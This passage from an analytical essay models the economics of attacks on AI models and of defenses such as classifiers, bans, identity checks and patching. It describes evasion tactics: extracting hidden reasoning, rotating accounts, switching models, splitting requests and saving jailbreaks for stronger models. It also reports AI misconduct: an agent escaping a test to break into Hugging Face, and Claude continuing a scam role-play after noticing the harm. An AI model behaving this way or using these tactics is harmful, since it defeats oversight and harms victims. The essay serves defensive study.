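According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly forwarded some of their own customers' questions to Claude, passed the answers back and kept copies for training. This saved them the work of inventing varied questions. The customers paid for a service they believed came from a Chinese model. Another company, SenseTime, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. Such purchases don't appear in a count of a company's own requests, so the table understates how much material the companies obtained.

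A campaign of this size can also justify extensive testing of techniques. Claude reasons through a problem before it answers, and Anthropic hides or summarizes this reasoning because it is especially useful for training. One company tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. If each test cost ten cents, the experiment cost about $1,200. Spread over a million later exchanges, that adds about a tenth of a cent to each. An attacker who wanted only one piece of hidden reasoning would have little reason to pay for such a search.

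The copiers responded to Anthropic's resistance with displacement, which means moving to another method, account or model when one becomes harder to use. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Anthropic reports that Zhipu's employees chose these models specifically because they considered the safeguards weaker.

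Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it bases its attributions largely on account data that outsiders can't check. It also counts exchanges rather than training examples. Zhipu, for instance, used many of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

In February, Anthropic also used the campaigns to defend US export controls on chips. It argued that these Chinese companies' rapid progress depends in significant part on capabilities taken from American models, so that progress doesn't show that the controls have failed. The numbers of exchanges don't show how much the copying contributed to that progress, but Anthropic's account of large-scale copying is detailed and fits the economics.

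### Simple pretexts and real craft in threat reports

AI companies also publish reports on people they have banned for misuse. The case studies in these reports can't provide a reliable figure for the share of people who relied on a simple pretext or just kept asking, because the companies pick unusual cases. Anthropic states that those in its September report "aren't typical misuse". But if even the unusual cases relied on simple methods, the ordinary ones probably did too.

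A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a few of them, Claude's reasoning showed that it had noticed the harm, but it continued. The studio didn't need a jailbreak because its pretext worked nearly every time. The case also shows how AI can remove the expense that Herley thought made scammers selective. The studio could afford to send an average of up to about 94 messages per person because a model wrote them, although it still hired people for video calls.

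Other attackers avoided suspicion by asking for little at a time. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT* describes a case from OpenAI's June 2025 report in which Russian-speaking malware developers opened ChatGPT accounts with temporary email addresses, used each account for a single session, and made one small improvement per session. A ban would have removed only an account they were about to abandon, and no single conversation revealed the whole project.

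Several people switched models after refusals. Anthropic's biology cases include a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. When Anthropic's classifier blocked work on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity, the platform's developers routed such requests to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. In another case, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals spent weeks using two of Anthropic's weaker models because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked the work. Anthropic doesn't claim that these scientists intended harm. Both cases suggest that someone blocked by a strong safeguard may prefer switching to a less restricted model over finding a better jailbreak.

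OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes people who use different models at different stages of an operation. Some influence campaigns in that report continued with other tools after ChatGPT refused to help, according to Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*. A company that sees only its own model's refusals can't tell how often this happens.

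The clearest examples of craft are in how people used AI against their victims. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organizations. It had AI agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until the products no longer detected it. Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, had Claude search security products and network equipment for unknown flaws around the clock. One of their workflows found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The activist with the stolen keys found a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, built an attack for it with Claude's help and used the attack on at least four sites.

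These cases complicate the theory that attackers avoid building new exploits while old ones still work. Anthropic maintains that the attacks were of a familiar kind, but that AI changed their economics by doing much of the skilled work. In the break-even formula, this lowers the fixed cost, F, so we should expect more attackers to build their own exploits. OpenAI's earlier *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) described less change, with people mostly adding AI to methods they already used. The difference could be due to better models, but also to different choices about which cases to publish.

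Data on a larger group of attackers suggest that skill is becoming a poor guide to danger. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk based on the user's intentions and methods, how much the model could help, and the actual or potential harm. Technical skill, as Claude judged it from the user's prompts and tools, had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, and so explained about 8% of the variation. The highest-scoring attacker used about as many techniques as each of dozens of medium-risk attackers, but had built software that let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack with little supervision.

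The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain part of the increase. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably leaves out people who tried once or twice and gave up. The 832 accounts are therefore a small and unusual sample of those Anthropic bans. Their scores measure how dangerous people's use of Claude was, not how much effort they spent getting past its safeguards.

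## When crafted attacks pay, and why they may go unseen

Most of the real attacks described so far were crude, copied or slightly reworded. They may not be the main danger, though, because a tally of attempts counts a request for a tasteless joke the same as a request for help with a weapon.

### A few attempts can do most of the harm

Clymer and colleagues calculate risk by multiplying the number of attempts, the average chance of success and the damage from each success. In an invented example, a provider receives a million attempts in a year, ten of them crafted.

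| | Crude attempts | Crafted attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 999,990 | 10 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 50% |
| Damage per success | $100 | $10 million |
| Expected damage | $1 million | $50 million |
| Share of attempts | 99.999% | 0.001% |
| Share of expected damage | 2% | 98% |

If the provider cut the crude attempts' chance of success to 0.01%, the number of successful attacks would fall by about 99%, but expected damage would fall by less than 2%.

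The result depends mostly on how much damage a crafted success does, which is the hardest number to estimate. If a crafted success did $100,000 of damage instead of $10 million, crafted attempts would account for only a third of the expected damage. Crude attempts can occasionally do severe damage too. If one crude success in 10,000 did $10 million of damage, their share of the expected damage would rise from 2% to 18%.

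People who had no part in making a crafted attack can also use it to do harm. Clymer and colleagues simulated what happens when a universal jailbreak suddenly becomes available to everyone. With their example numbers, risk crossed the developer's limit three months later, which left time to respond. But they assumed that a harmful project takes weeks or months. If someone could cause large-scale harm within a few days, the one month they allow for a response would be too long.

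States can afford fixed costs that would ruin a spammer, and they account for many of the attacks on valuable targets. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* summarizes a lecture by Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The agency handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and believed about 75% were linked to states.

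Severe harm doesn't always require a new attack, though. According to CPO Magazine, very few groups and known flaws were behind the most severe incidents in an NCSC report. Three flaws accounted for 29 of the incidents the agency handled. That count doesn't show how many of them happened before a patch was available.

### When a noisy attack is worse than none

A spammer can ignore failures, but someone trying to enter one valuable system may get caught because of them. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability q of raising an alarm that ends the attack. The chance of succeeding before the alarm is

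p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

If one crude attempt in 1,000 works and one failure in 100 raises an alarm that ends the attack, the attacker has a 9% chance of success, even with unlimited attempts. A crafted method that works half the time raises that chance to 99%. If success is worth $10 million, the crafted method adds about $9 million to the expected gain, so it could be worth a fixed cost of several million dollars.

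The alarm may also harm the attacker, for example by leading to an arrest or the loss of a weakness they could have used later. With these numbers, the crude attack is worse for the attacker than doing nothing if that harm exceeds about a tenth of the value of success. For hidden text on a public web page, q is close to zero, so volume keeps its advantage.

Repetition also fails when the attacker cannot complete one of the steps, because, as Vauda points out in *Failure got cheap*, the chance of completing an attack is the product of the chances at each step. Vauda's example is Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. In British and American government tests, it never achieved the most serious kind of software exploit in 41 tries, while leading closed models did so in 20 of 41. But zero in 41 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. At that rate, an attacker would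 need only about 14 tries per success.

### Saving a jailbreak for a better model

Some attackers may have a good jailbreak and choose not to use it yet. The blogger dlscience, in *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, argues that using a jailbreak makes it easier for the provider to find and block, while waiting gives the attacker a more capable model to misuse. If the attacker waits D months, the expected value is

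U(D) = 2^(−D/h) × (1 + D/t)

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, which halves every h months (its half-life). The second is the value of using it if it works, which starts at 1 and rises by 1 each time models' capabilities double, every t months.

To find the best delay, we differentiate and set the result to zero:

2^(−D/h) × [1/t − (ln 2 / h) × (1 + D/t)] = 0

The factor in front of the bracket is never zero, so the bracket must be. That gives 1 + D/t = h / (t × ln 2), and therefore

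D* = max(0, h / ln 2 − t)

The maximum is there because nobody can wait a negative amount of time.

For t, dlscience uses 4.3 months, the research organization METR's estimate of the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete. If the jailbreak's half-life is six months, the best delay is 8.66 − 4.3, or about 4.4 months. By then the jailbreak has a 60% chance of still working and is worth about twice as much, so its expected value is 1.22 instead of 1.

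Waiting therefore gains 22% on average but carries a 40% chance of ending up with nothing, so many attackers would reasonably refuse to wait. Waiting is also pointless if the half-life is shorter than t × ln 2, or about three months.

The best delay also depends on which capability the attacker needs. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated the doubling time for cyberattack skills at 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026.

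| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay if t = 4.3 months | If t = 4.7 months | If t = 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | About a day | None | None |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 4.0 months | 0.7 months |
| 12 months | 13.0 months | 12.6 months | 9.3 months |

dlscience doesn't estimate the half-life of real jailbreaks, but cites research suggesting that secret software exploits survive for about five years. With a five-year half-life, the formula recommends waiting almost seven years. A company can patch its own model for everyone at once, so jailbreaks probably don't last nearly as long.

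### What would make an attacker use it sooner

The formula is sensitive to the assumption that value grows by the same amount with each doubling of capability. If value doubled every t months instead, the expected value would be 2^(D/t − D/h). With a doubling time of 4.3 months, an attacker with a half-life of six months would always gain by waiting longer, while one with a half-life of four months should act immediately. Value may also jump at a threshold. If today's models can't help with a particular attack, an attacker who holds the jailbreak until a model can loses only the chance to sell it.

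Rivals make waiting riskier. Suppose four other people have the same jailbreak, and each has a 50% chance of exposing it within two years. Together they cut its half-life from six months to three, and the best delay before using it falls from 4.4 months to about a day. Each rival can make the same calculation, so they may all race to use it first.

Freely downloadable models are another source of competition. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found that these models trailed closed ones in cyberattack skills by four to seven months, and that people could easily bypass their safeguards. If the lag is L months, a closed model is worth 1 + D/t to the attacker and an open one 1 + (D − L)/t. The difference, L/t, is the jailbreak's extra value. It doesn't grow while the attacker waits, because the open model improves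 too, so the attacker should use the jailbreak at once.

This objection is weaker if the lag grows. AISI found a smaller lag than in 2025 but warned that this didn't predict whether open models would match the latest jumps by closed ones. The lag also differs between skills. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it planned to release for download. According to Vauda, it narrowly beat the leading closed models on a test of finding flaws but was about 20 points behind on a test of exploiting them. A jailbreak of a closed model would still have been useful for exploiting flaws.

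The argument for saving jailbreaks also assumes that safeguards keep improving. Otherwise an attacker could find another jailbreak when a better model arrives, and dlscience concedes that some new models fall to very common ones. Davies attributes the progress so far more to companies' effort and investment than to smarter models. In AISI's tests, general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance between models. Saving a jailbreak therefore makes the most sense against a company whose safeguards improve enough to make new jailbreaks hard to find, but slowly enough that the old one still works.

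Finally, an attacker can use a jailbreak now and still have it for later. Someone who uses it once a month on harmless-looking tasks might keep it for a long time. dlscience thinks it "reasonably likely" that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks or limiting their use, but doesn't identify any. In the model, waiting can be rational, but that is weak evidence that anyone is doing it.

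### Why crafted attacks are missing from the records

Even without deliberate stockpiling, records of attacks underrepresent crafted ones. Suppose defenders have a one-in-1,000 chance of noticing each use of a method. They will almost certainly discover a crude method used 10,000 times, but they have only a 0.5% chance of discovering a crafted method used five times. If attackers had 100 methods of each kind, defenders would know about nearly all the crude ones and probably none of the crafted ones.

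The attacks we can observe are mostly those that were easy enough to repeat, conspicuous enough to be detected, or disclosed voluntarily. Researchers publish jailbreaks, contestants submit them for prizes, and hobbyists post them for admiration. People who want to keep using a jailbreak have reason not to disclose it. Published tests can also miss crafted attacks. FAR.AI, for example, left out adaptive attacks because of their cost.

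Noise can also hide a success. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Vauda's account, based on the two companies' reports, describes 17,600 recorded actions, most of which failed. Those failures hid the few that worked. Hugging Face's security software connected the signals but rated their severity too low and didn't alert the staff on call. Noise makes an alarm more likely, but someone still has to recognize that the alarm is important.

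We may also see few crafted jailbreaks because hardly any exist. In November, Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* reported that experts still hadn't seen exploitation keep pace with the surge in known software flaws. Attackers may be saving new exploits, using them quietly, or content with the old ones, and we can't tell which from the lack of observed attacks alone.

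### How to look for them

If attackers are saving jailbreaks for better models, several should appear soon after a major release, and they should also work on older models. Investigators could test this by trying each newly discovered jailbreak on earlier versions. If a jailbreak would have worked six months earlier, someone may have had it all that time, or may have found it only recently. Several such jailbreaks appearing in the same week would be better evidence that attackers had been saving them.

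Providers can also search their old logs once they learn what to look for, much as researchers found forgotten zero-day attacks in records of downloaded files. Vauda describes a review of 141,006 test runs that Anthropic began on July 23, 2026. The next day, Anthropic identified three incidents in which Claude had reached real systems. These were accidents in the company's own tests, but they show that a rare event can go unnoticed in a large archive until someone looks for it.

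Such searches can be expensive. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reportedly spent three million GPU-hours searching more than seven billion log entries, computing time that outside experts valued at between $4 million and $15 million. Searches also can't find a jailbreak that an attacker has saved but never used, because it leaves no log entries.

Offering money can reveal unused attacks. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case pays people who report jailbreaks and buys others on black markets when the price falls to what an inexperienced attacker might pay. It also has testers search for months at a time and buy jailbreaks as attackers would. If a $50,000 offer brings in a previously unknown jailbreak, at least one secret attack existed. If nobody responds, either no one has a secret jailbreak or those who do expect to earn more by keeping it.

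Another approach borrows from ecology, where researchers estimate an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. Suppose one team finds 20 jailbreaks, a second team working independently finds 25, and five are on both lists. The second team has found a quarter of the first team's jailbreaks. If it also found a quarter of all jailbreaks, there are about 100, and the two teams have found 40 of them. But teams tend to find the same easy ones, so the true number is probably higher.

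### Attacks that are both numerous and tailored

The choice between volume and sophistication matters less when software builds the attacks. If an AI system could build the $5,000 attack from the earlier break-even example for $50, the attack would pay for itself after about five successes instead of 501. An attacker might then build a different attack for each target and still reach thousands.

*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes hackers building new software for each victim, which makes it harder to recognize a group by its tools. Eric Loui, of the security company CrowdStrike, described an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina in which the attacker named the target and asked a model to find a way in. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. Loui said the safeguards on the older models such attackers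 use are easy to overcome, and that an attacker can just start a new session and try again. So an attacker can get past a model's safeguards by trying repeatedly, then have the model tailor the attack to the victim.

More capable models are better at attacking other AI models, but their success drops sharply when the target is more capable than they are. Automated search has also bypassed hardened safeguards.

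Measurements of AI attackers' cost and success have changed quickly. In May 2025, according to Vauda, OpenAI's o3 could "almost" find one serious Linux flaw without help. The figures below for software flaws also come from Vauda. The two networks are AISI simulations, and Bowley (2026) estimates the cost for the easier one in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*.

| Attacker and task | Success | Cost |
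|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, finding flaws in the operating system OpenBSD, April 2026 | Found a 27-year-old flaw in about 1,000 runs | Under $20,000 in total |
| Claude Mythos Preview, exploiting a known Linux flaw, April 2026 | Working exploit in about a day | Under $2,000 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, small and weakly defended network, April 2026 | 3 of 10 runs | About $2,900–3,500 per success |
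| GPT-6.2 Astra, AISI's hardest network, December 2026 | 12 of 12 runs | About $50 for the quickest run |

In April, Bowley estimated that a human expert could break into the easier network for $1,750 to $2,625, less than the model's cost per success. The December result suggests that this advantage didn't last, although the quickest run cost $50 and others may have cost more. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the harder network had no planted way in, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

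Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. The test conditions also favored the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test measures the cost of an attack after someone has got past the safeguards, and gives little information about the cost of getting past them.

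Attacks on real networks have so far been less inventive. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), three NCSC staff describe a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports their conclusion that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but none of the weaknesses were new. The tools searched exhaustively and gave the typical attacker no capability that wasn't already available.

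This fits the theory that attackers avoid unnecessary work, since they have less need for new exploits when old flaws are easy to find. We would also expect this if quieter attacks were escaping notice, because the agency was describing incidents that organizations had detected and reported. The NCSC staff say current tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warn that future ones may be built mainly for stealth.

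## How defenses change the attacker's choice

In the break-even example, a failed attempt cost the attacker one cent and nothing else. Now suppose that each attempt, crude or crafted, has a chance q of costing the attacker an account, and that a new account costs A. A success then costs a volume attacker

(c + qA) / p

and a crafted attacker F/m + (c′ + qA)/p′. If one attempt in 100 leads to a ban and an account costs $5, bans add five cents to every attempt. The price of a success by volume rises from $10 to $60, while the price of using a finished crafted attack rises only from two cents to 12. Crafting is now cheaper above about 84 successes, instead of 501.

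Account bans mostly affect high-volume attacks, because a crude attacker loses about ten accounts per success, while an attacker using a crafted attack loses one every 50 successes. How an attacker responds depends on how many answers they want and what each is worth to them. In this table, the crafted attack keeps working for as long as the attacker needs it.

| What the attacker wants | Cheapest method without bans | Cheapest method with bans | Response |
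|---|---|---|---|
| 10 answers worth $30 each | Volume, $100 | Volume, $600 | Gives up |
| 10 answers worth $1,000 each | Volume, $100 | Volume, $600 | Pays more and carries on |
| 200 answers worth $30 each | Volume, $2,000 | Crafting, $5,024 | Switches to crafting |
| 1,000 answers worth $30 each | Crafting, $5,020 | Crafting, $5,120 | Hardly notices |

Making attempts expensive therefore stops some attackers and pushes others toward more sophisticated attacks. The third attacker's profit falls from $4,000 to $976, so the provider still gains something. But if that attacker publishes the finished attack, anyone can copy it for 12 cents per success. To prevent this, the provider also has to shorten the time the attack works. If a patch arrives after 50 successes, each success costs the attacker just over $100, compared with $60 using volume.

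### Lowering the chance of success

Classifiers reduce p, the chance that an attempt works. Anthropic trains its "constitutional" classifiers on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. In the first version, one classifier read the request and another read the answer as the model wrote it and could stop the answer partway. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that the share of new jailbreak attempts involving chemical weapons that got through fell from 86% to under 5%. A success would therefore take at least 17 times as many attempts if all requests were equally hard. The classifiers also raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

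Testers later beat this design with sophisticated attacks. Some scattered pieces of a forbidden request through harmless material, and others got the model to disguise its answer so that it looked innocent on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) introduces a classifier that reads the answer together with the request, then reduces the computation needed by screening in two stages. In the final version, a probe that adds very little computation reads signals the model already produces while writing, and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier.

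| System | Testers' attempts | Serious vulnerabilities found | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The savings in computing are clear, but the security gain from the last step is uncertain. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. A vulnerability counted as serious if it produced reasonably detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

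Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025. But their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop must have had causes other than the change in design. The 0.05% includes justified refusals as well as mistakes.

Experts working outside the bounty program still found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort. This fits the break-even formula, in which a lower p favors crafting. Jailbreaking may make the answers worse, though. Two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other.

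A lower p adds the most work for a person who keeps rewording one request. It also discourages casual users, who tend to stop after a few refusals. Someone who hides text on a web page will succeed less often but has almost as much reason to try, because the additional failures take no extra effort.

### A million false alarms a day

A provider that receives a billion requests a day, with a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, would get about a million false alarms a day. If one request in 100,000 were an attack and the classifier caught 95% of those, it would also raise 9,500 correct alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. At one minute per alarm, checking them all would take about 2,100 people working eight hours a day.

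The provider can tolerate blocking a million harmless requests if users can rephrase them, but it can't ban a million customers a day, so bans have to depend on repeated flags. Someone who sends 20 harmless messages a day has a 45% chance of at least one false flag in a month, but only about a 0.04% chance of five or more if the errors are random. A person who makes 1,000 crude attempts at one forbidden answer will probably get hundreds of flags.

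In practice, the errors tend to affect people who ask about sensitive subjects every day. A toxicologist or a security researcher may reach five flags within a week. A higher threshold protects these people, but it also protects the many casual jailbreakers who make three attempts each.

### Charging everyone for each attempt

A provider could charge every user a little more per message instead of judging which users are attackers. In 1992, the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed something similar for email, an approach later known as proof of work. The sender's computer has to solve a puzzle before each message goes out. This takes a few seconds of an ordinary person's idle computing time, but a spammer sending millions of messages runs out of computing time.

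Laurie and Clayton, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists. If spammers bought their own computers and could charge a tenth of a cent per email, a 43-second puzzle would limit each machine to 2,000 emails a day, too few to be profitable.

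But spammers could also use stolen machines. If they controlled a million of them, keeping spam down to 1% of legitimate email would require a puzzle of almost six minutes per email, which would limit each machine to 250 emails a day. That is about four times what the average honest user sends. Among roughly 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, 1.56% sent more than four times the average in a day. Many people also switch on their computers just before they write, so they can't spread the puzzles over 24 hours. When emails are counted by the hour, the puzzle would have delayed 13% of customers.

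An honest business would have to buy more computers or send less email, while the spammer would use other people's machines. In a later mailing-list post, *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, Clayton added that spammers could afford to buy computers anyway, so the puzzle would eliminate only the least profitable spam.

Liu and Camp (2006), in *When Proof of Work Works*, replied that the difficulty of the proof-of-work puzzle should depend on the sender's reputation. In their simulation, a trusted sender's puzzle takes 10 seconds and a new or suspected sender's takes 350. Each time the filter detects spam, the sender must solve the 350-second puzzle for each of the next 14 emails. With a filter that catches 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of honest email, spammers spend an average of 349 seconds per email and honest senders spend 52. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War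 On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, similarly proposed requiring puzzles only for email that looks like spam.

This answers much of the objection, but it makes the scheme depend on a good filter. Even with 1% false accusations, honest senders pay about five times the trusted price.

The same reasoning favors bans over a general surcharge on AI models. A surcharge of five cents per message would raise the volume attacker's cost to $60, just as the bans did, but someone who sends 600 harmless messages a month would pay an extra $30. If the provider instead wrongly bans an account once in every 100,000 harmless messages, and a new account costs $5, that person loses an average of three cents a month. An attacker using a stolen key pays neither the surcharge nor the cost of a new account.

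### Making accounts harder to replace

Bans are a weak penalty if a new account costs almost nothing, so some providers now check identities. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users may have to show a government photo ID and take a live selfie to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine checks. In June, SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reported that, according to a spokesperson, the policy change applied to a small group of flagged accounts and gave their owners a way to appeal.

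OpenAI requires organizations that build on its models to verify an ID, and each ID can verify only one organization every 90 days, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. Under such a rule, an attacker who relies on volume and needs ten accounts per success would have to wait more than two years for one success, unless they had other people's IDs. An attacker who crafts each attempt carefully and loses an account every 50 successes would wait 90 days after each loss.

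Identity checks can hurt honest users too. In Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, said they lost their Claude accounts after such checks. Anthropic hasn't confirmed that nationality was the reason. A criminal with a stolen key can pass as its owner, but these users can't easily open another account.

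Rate limits slow the attacker down. If an account can send only 50 messages a day on sensitive subjects, a crude attacker needs 20 days to make 1,000 attempts, while a crafted attack that works half the time still yields 25 answers a day. A rate limit alone therefore encourages crafting. If the provider also patches within a day, the crafted attack yields only 25 successes per account, well short of 84. An attacker can get around the limit with more accounts, so the limit works best when accounts are hard to replace. Neither measure affects hidden text on a web page.

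### Looking beyond a single message

Some attackers split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts and spread them over a conversation. *TRACE* trains a small Llama model to review the whole conversation before each reply and weigh an innocent explanation against a hostile one. This cut the average success rate across seven kinds of multi-message attack from 75% to 14.5%, compared with 31% for the best alternative defense. The model still complied with 93% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, but refusing the other 7% would seriously inconvenience a chemist or a nurse.

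Reviewing one conversation at a time doesn't help against an attacker who opens a new account for each part of a task. The provider has to connect the accounts, for example through payment details or similar messages. Looking for similar messages should work well against people who copy a jailbreak. If 1,000 accounts each send the same one three times, no account stands out, but a text that appears 3,000 times does. The method should work less well against 1,000 people who each improvise, since their messages have little in common.

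Connecting similar messages also helps when many crude attempts hide a careful one. Suppose reviewers can read 1,000 flagged messages a day, and a carefully crafted attack raises one flag on each of five days. The reviewers have a 97% chance of reading at least one of the five if there are 2,000 flags a day, but only a 5% chance if there are 100,000. The attacker could create this cover for about $1,000 a day at a cent per message, or nearly $6,000 including the cost of bans, but other people's crude attempts will often provide it for free.

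Reviewers can remove much of the cover that volume provides by reading only one example from each group of near-copies. In the search of Common Crawl described earlier, 54 templates covered 95% of the prompt injections. If flagged jailbreaks were as repetitive, only about 5,000 of the 100,000 flags would need separate attention, and the chance of reading at least one of the five would rise to 67%.

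### Patching from a single example

Crude attacks also give the provider training data. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a provider can learn from a few examples. They took one successful example of each of six jailbreak methods, had a language model write 1,000 similar attacks per method, and trained a classifier on them. The classifier reduced the success rate of further attacks using the same methods by a factor of more than 240, and that of variants it hadn't seen by a factor of more than 15. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

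Averaged over both kinds of attack, 12% succeeded when the classifier trained on repeated copies of the original examples, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on the 1,000 new artificial ones. Training on a thousand nearly identical attempts from real users may therefore help little more than training on one of them, while adding an unfamiliar attempt can help a lot.

This kind of patching mainly reduces m, the number of successes a crafted attack produces before it stops working. It also hurts people who copy public jailbreaks and change a few words. But when attempts are cheap, even a large drop in a variant's success rate can leave it cheaper per success than crude attempts. In the example with bans, a crafted attack that works half the time costs 12 cents per success once someone has built it. If a patch makes every attempt with a variant 15 times less likely to work, a success costs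 $1.80. A 240-fold reduction raises the cost to about $29, still less than the $60 for crude attempts. The provider would have to keep patching as new variants appeared.

Real patches may do better than this because they may stop an attack completely on most requests instead of making every attempt less reliable. They may do worse if attackers learn how the provider generates its examples and design attacks to avoid them.

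Rapid patching also depends on the provider noticing a successful attack before it does much harm. Peng and colleagues assumed that someone could recognize harmful answers after the model gave them. They warn that patching may not be enough when one answer can cause substantial damage. Patching is better suited to stopping projects that need many exchanges over weeks, or attackers who first test a jailbreak on something trivial, such as getting the model to repeat a swear word.

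### Limits on a hijacked assistant

Most of these defenses do little to change the incentives for prompt injection on public web pages. The provider, or the company using the assistant, can instead reduce what each successful attack is worth. If hidden text hijacks 21 assistants and each can send $500, the attacker could take $10,500. If each assistant can make only one payment a day, of up to $20, without the user's approval, the attacker gets at most $420 on the first day.

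The attacker may still plant the text, because doing so costs less than $420. But such limits work even when the assistant fails to recognize the attack, and they apply equally to crude and crafted text. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) lists human approval and slower transfers among the ways defenders can delay an attacker, however fast the attacker's software is.

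Approval requests can produce false alarms. If an assistant asks about 50 harmless actions a day, the user may start approving requests without reading them. Asking only about payments, deletions and messages to strangers would interrupt the user less often, though private information could still leak through actions that seem harmless.

### When the attacker goes elsewhere

If one model is too hard to jailbreak, an attacker may switch to another company's, as Timm and colleagues warn, or to a downloadable one. Someone who runs a downloaded model can interfere directly with how it works and doesn't have to get past a provider's outer filters.

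Displacement, in which attackers switch to another model, limits how much deterrence one company can achieve. Suppose a success is worth $1,000 with the best model and $600 with a freely downloadable one that costs almost nothing to use. When jailbreaking the best model costs $10 per success, the attacker gains $990. If safeguards raise that cost to $400, the gain falls to $600, about the same as with the downloadable model. Above $400, the attacker switches, and further spending on safeguards has no effect on that attacker.

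The safeguard has still reduced the attacker's gain by $390. Its value depends on how much worse the alternative is. If the alternative can't do the job at all, switching to it gains the attacker nothing. Almost any model can write a simple phishing email, so strong safeguards on one model may achieve very little against that use.

Several people in the threat reports described earlier did switch, but those cases don't show how many others gave up.

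### How much another layer helps

Lohn asks how many layers of defense it takes to withstand a large increase in attacks. If each of n independent layers fails with probability x, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts gets through them all is

1 − (1 − xⁿ)^N

If three layers of defense each let through one attempt in ten, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, as in the base case. A fourth such layer reduces that to one in 10,000, so the attacker needs ten times as many attempts to get the same number of successes. Each further layer like these multiplies the required attempts by ten again.

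The advantage depends on the layers failing independently. A fourth classifier adds nothing if it misses the same attacks as the third. Cunningham and colleagues found that the judgments of their probe and an external classifier overlapped less than those of two external classifiers, and that combining the probe with the external classifier blocked more jailbreaks. Layers that examine different evidence are therefore more useful than several versions of the same filter.

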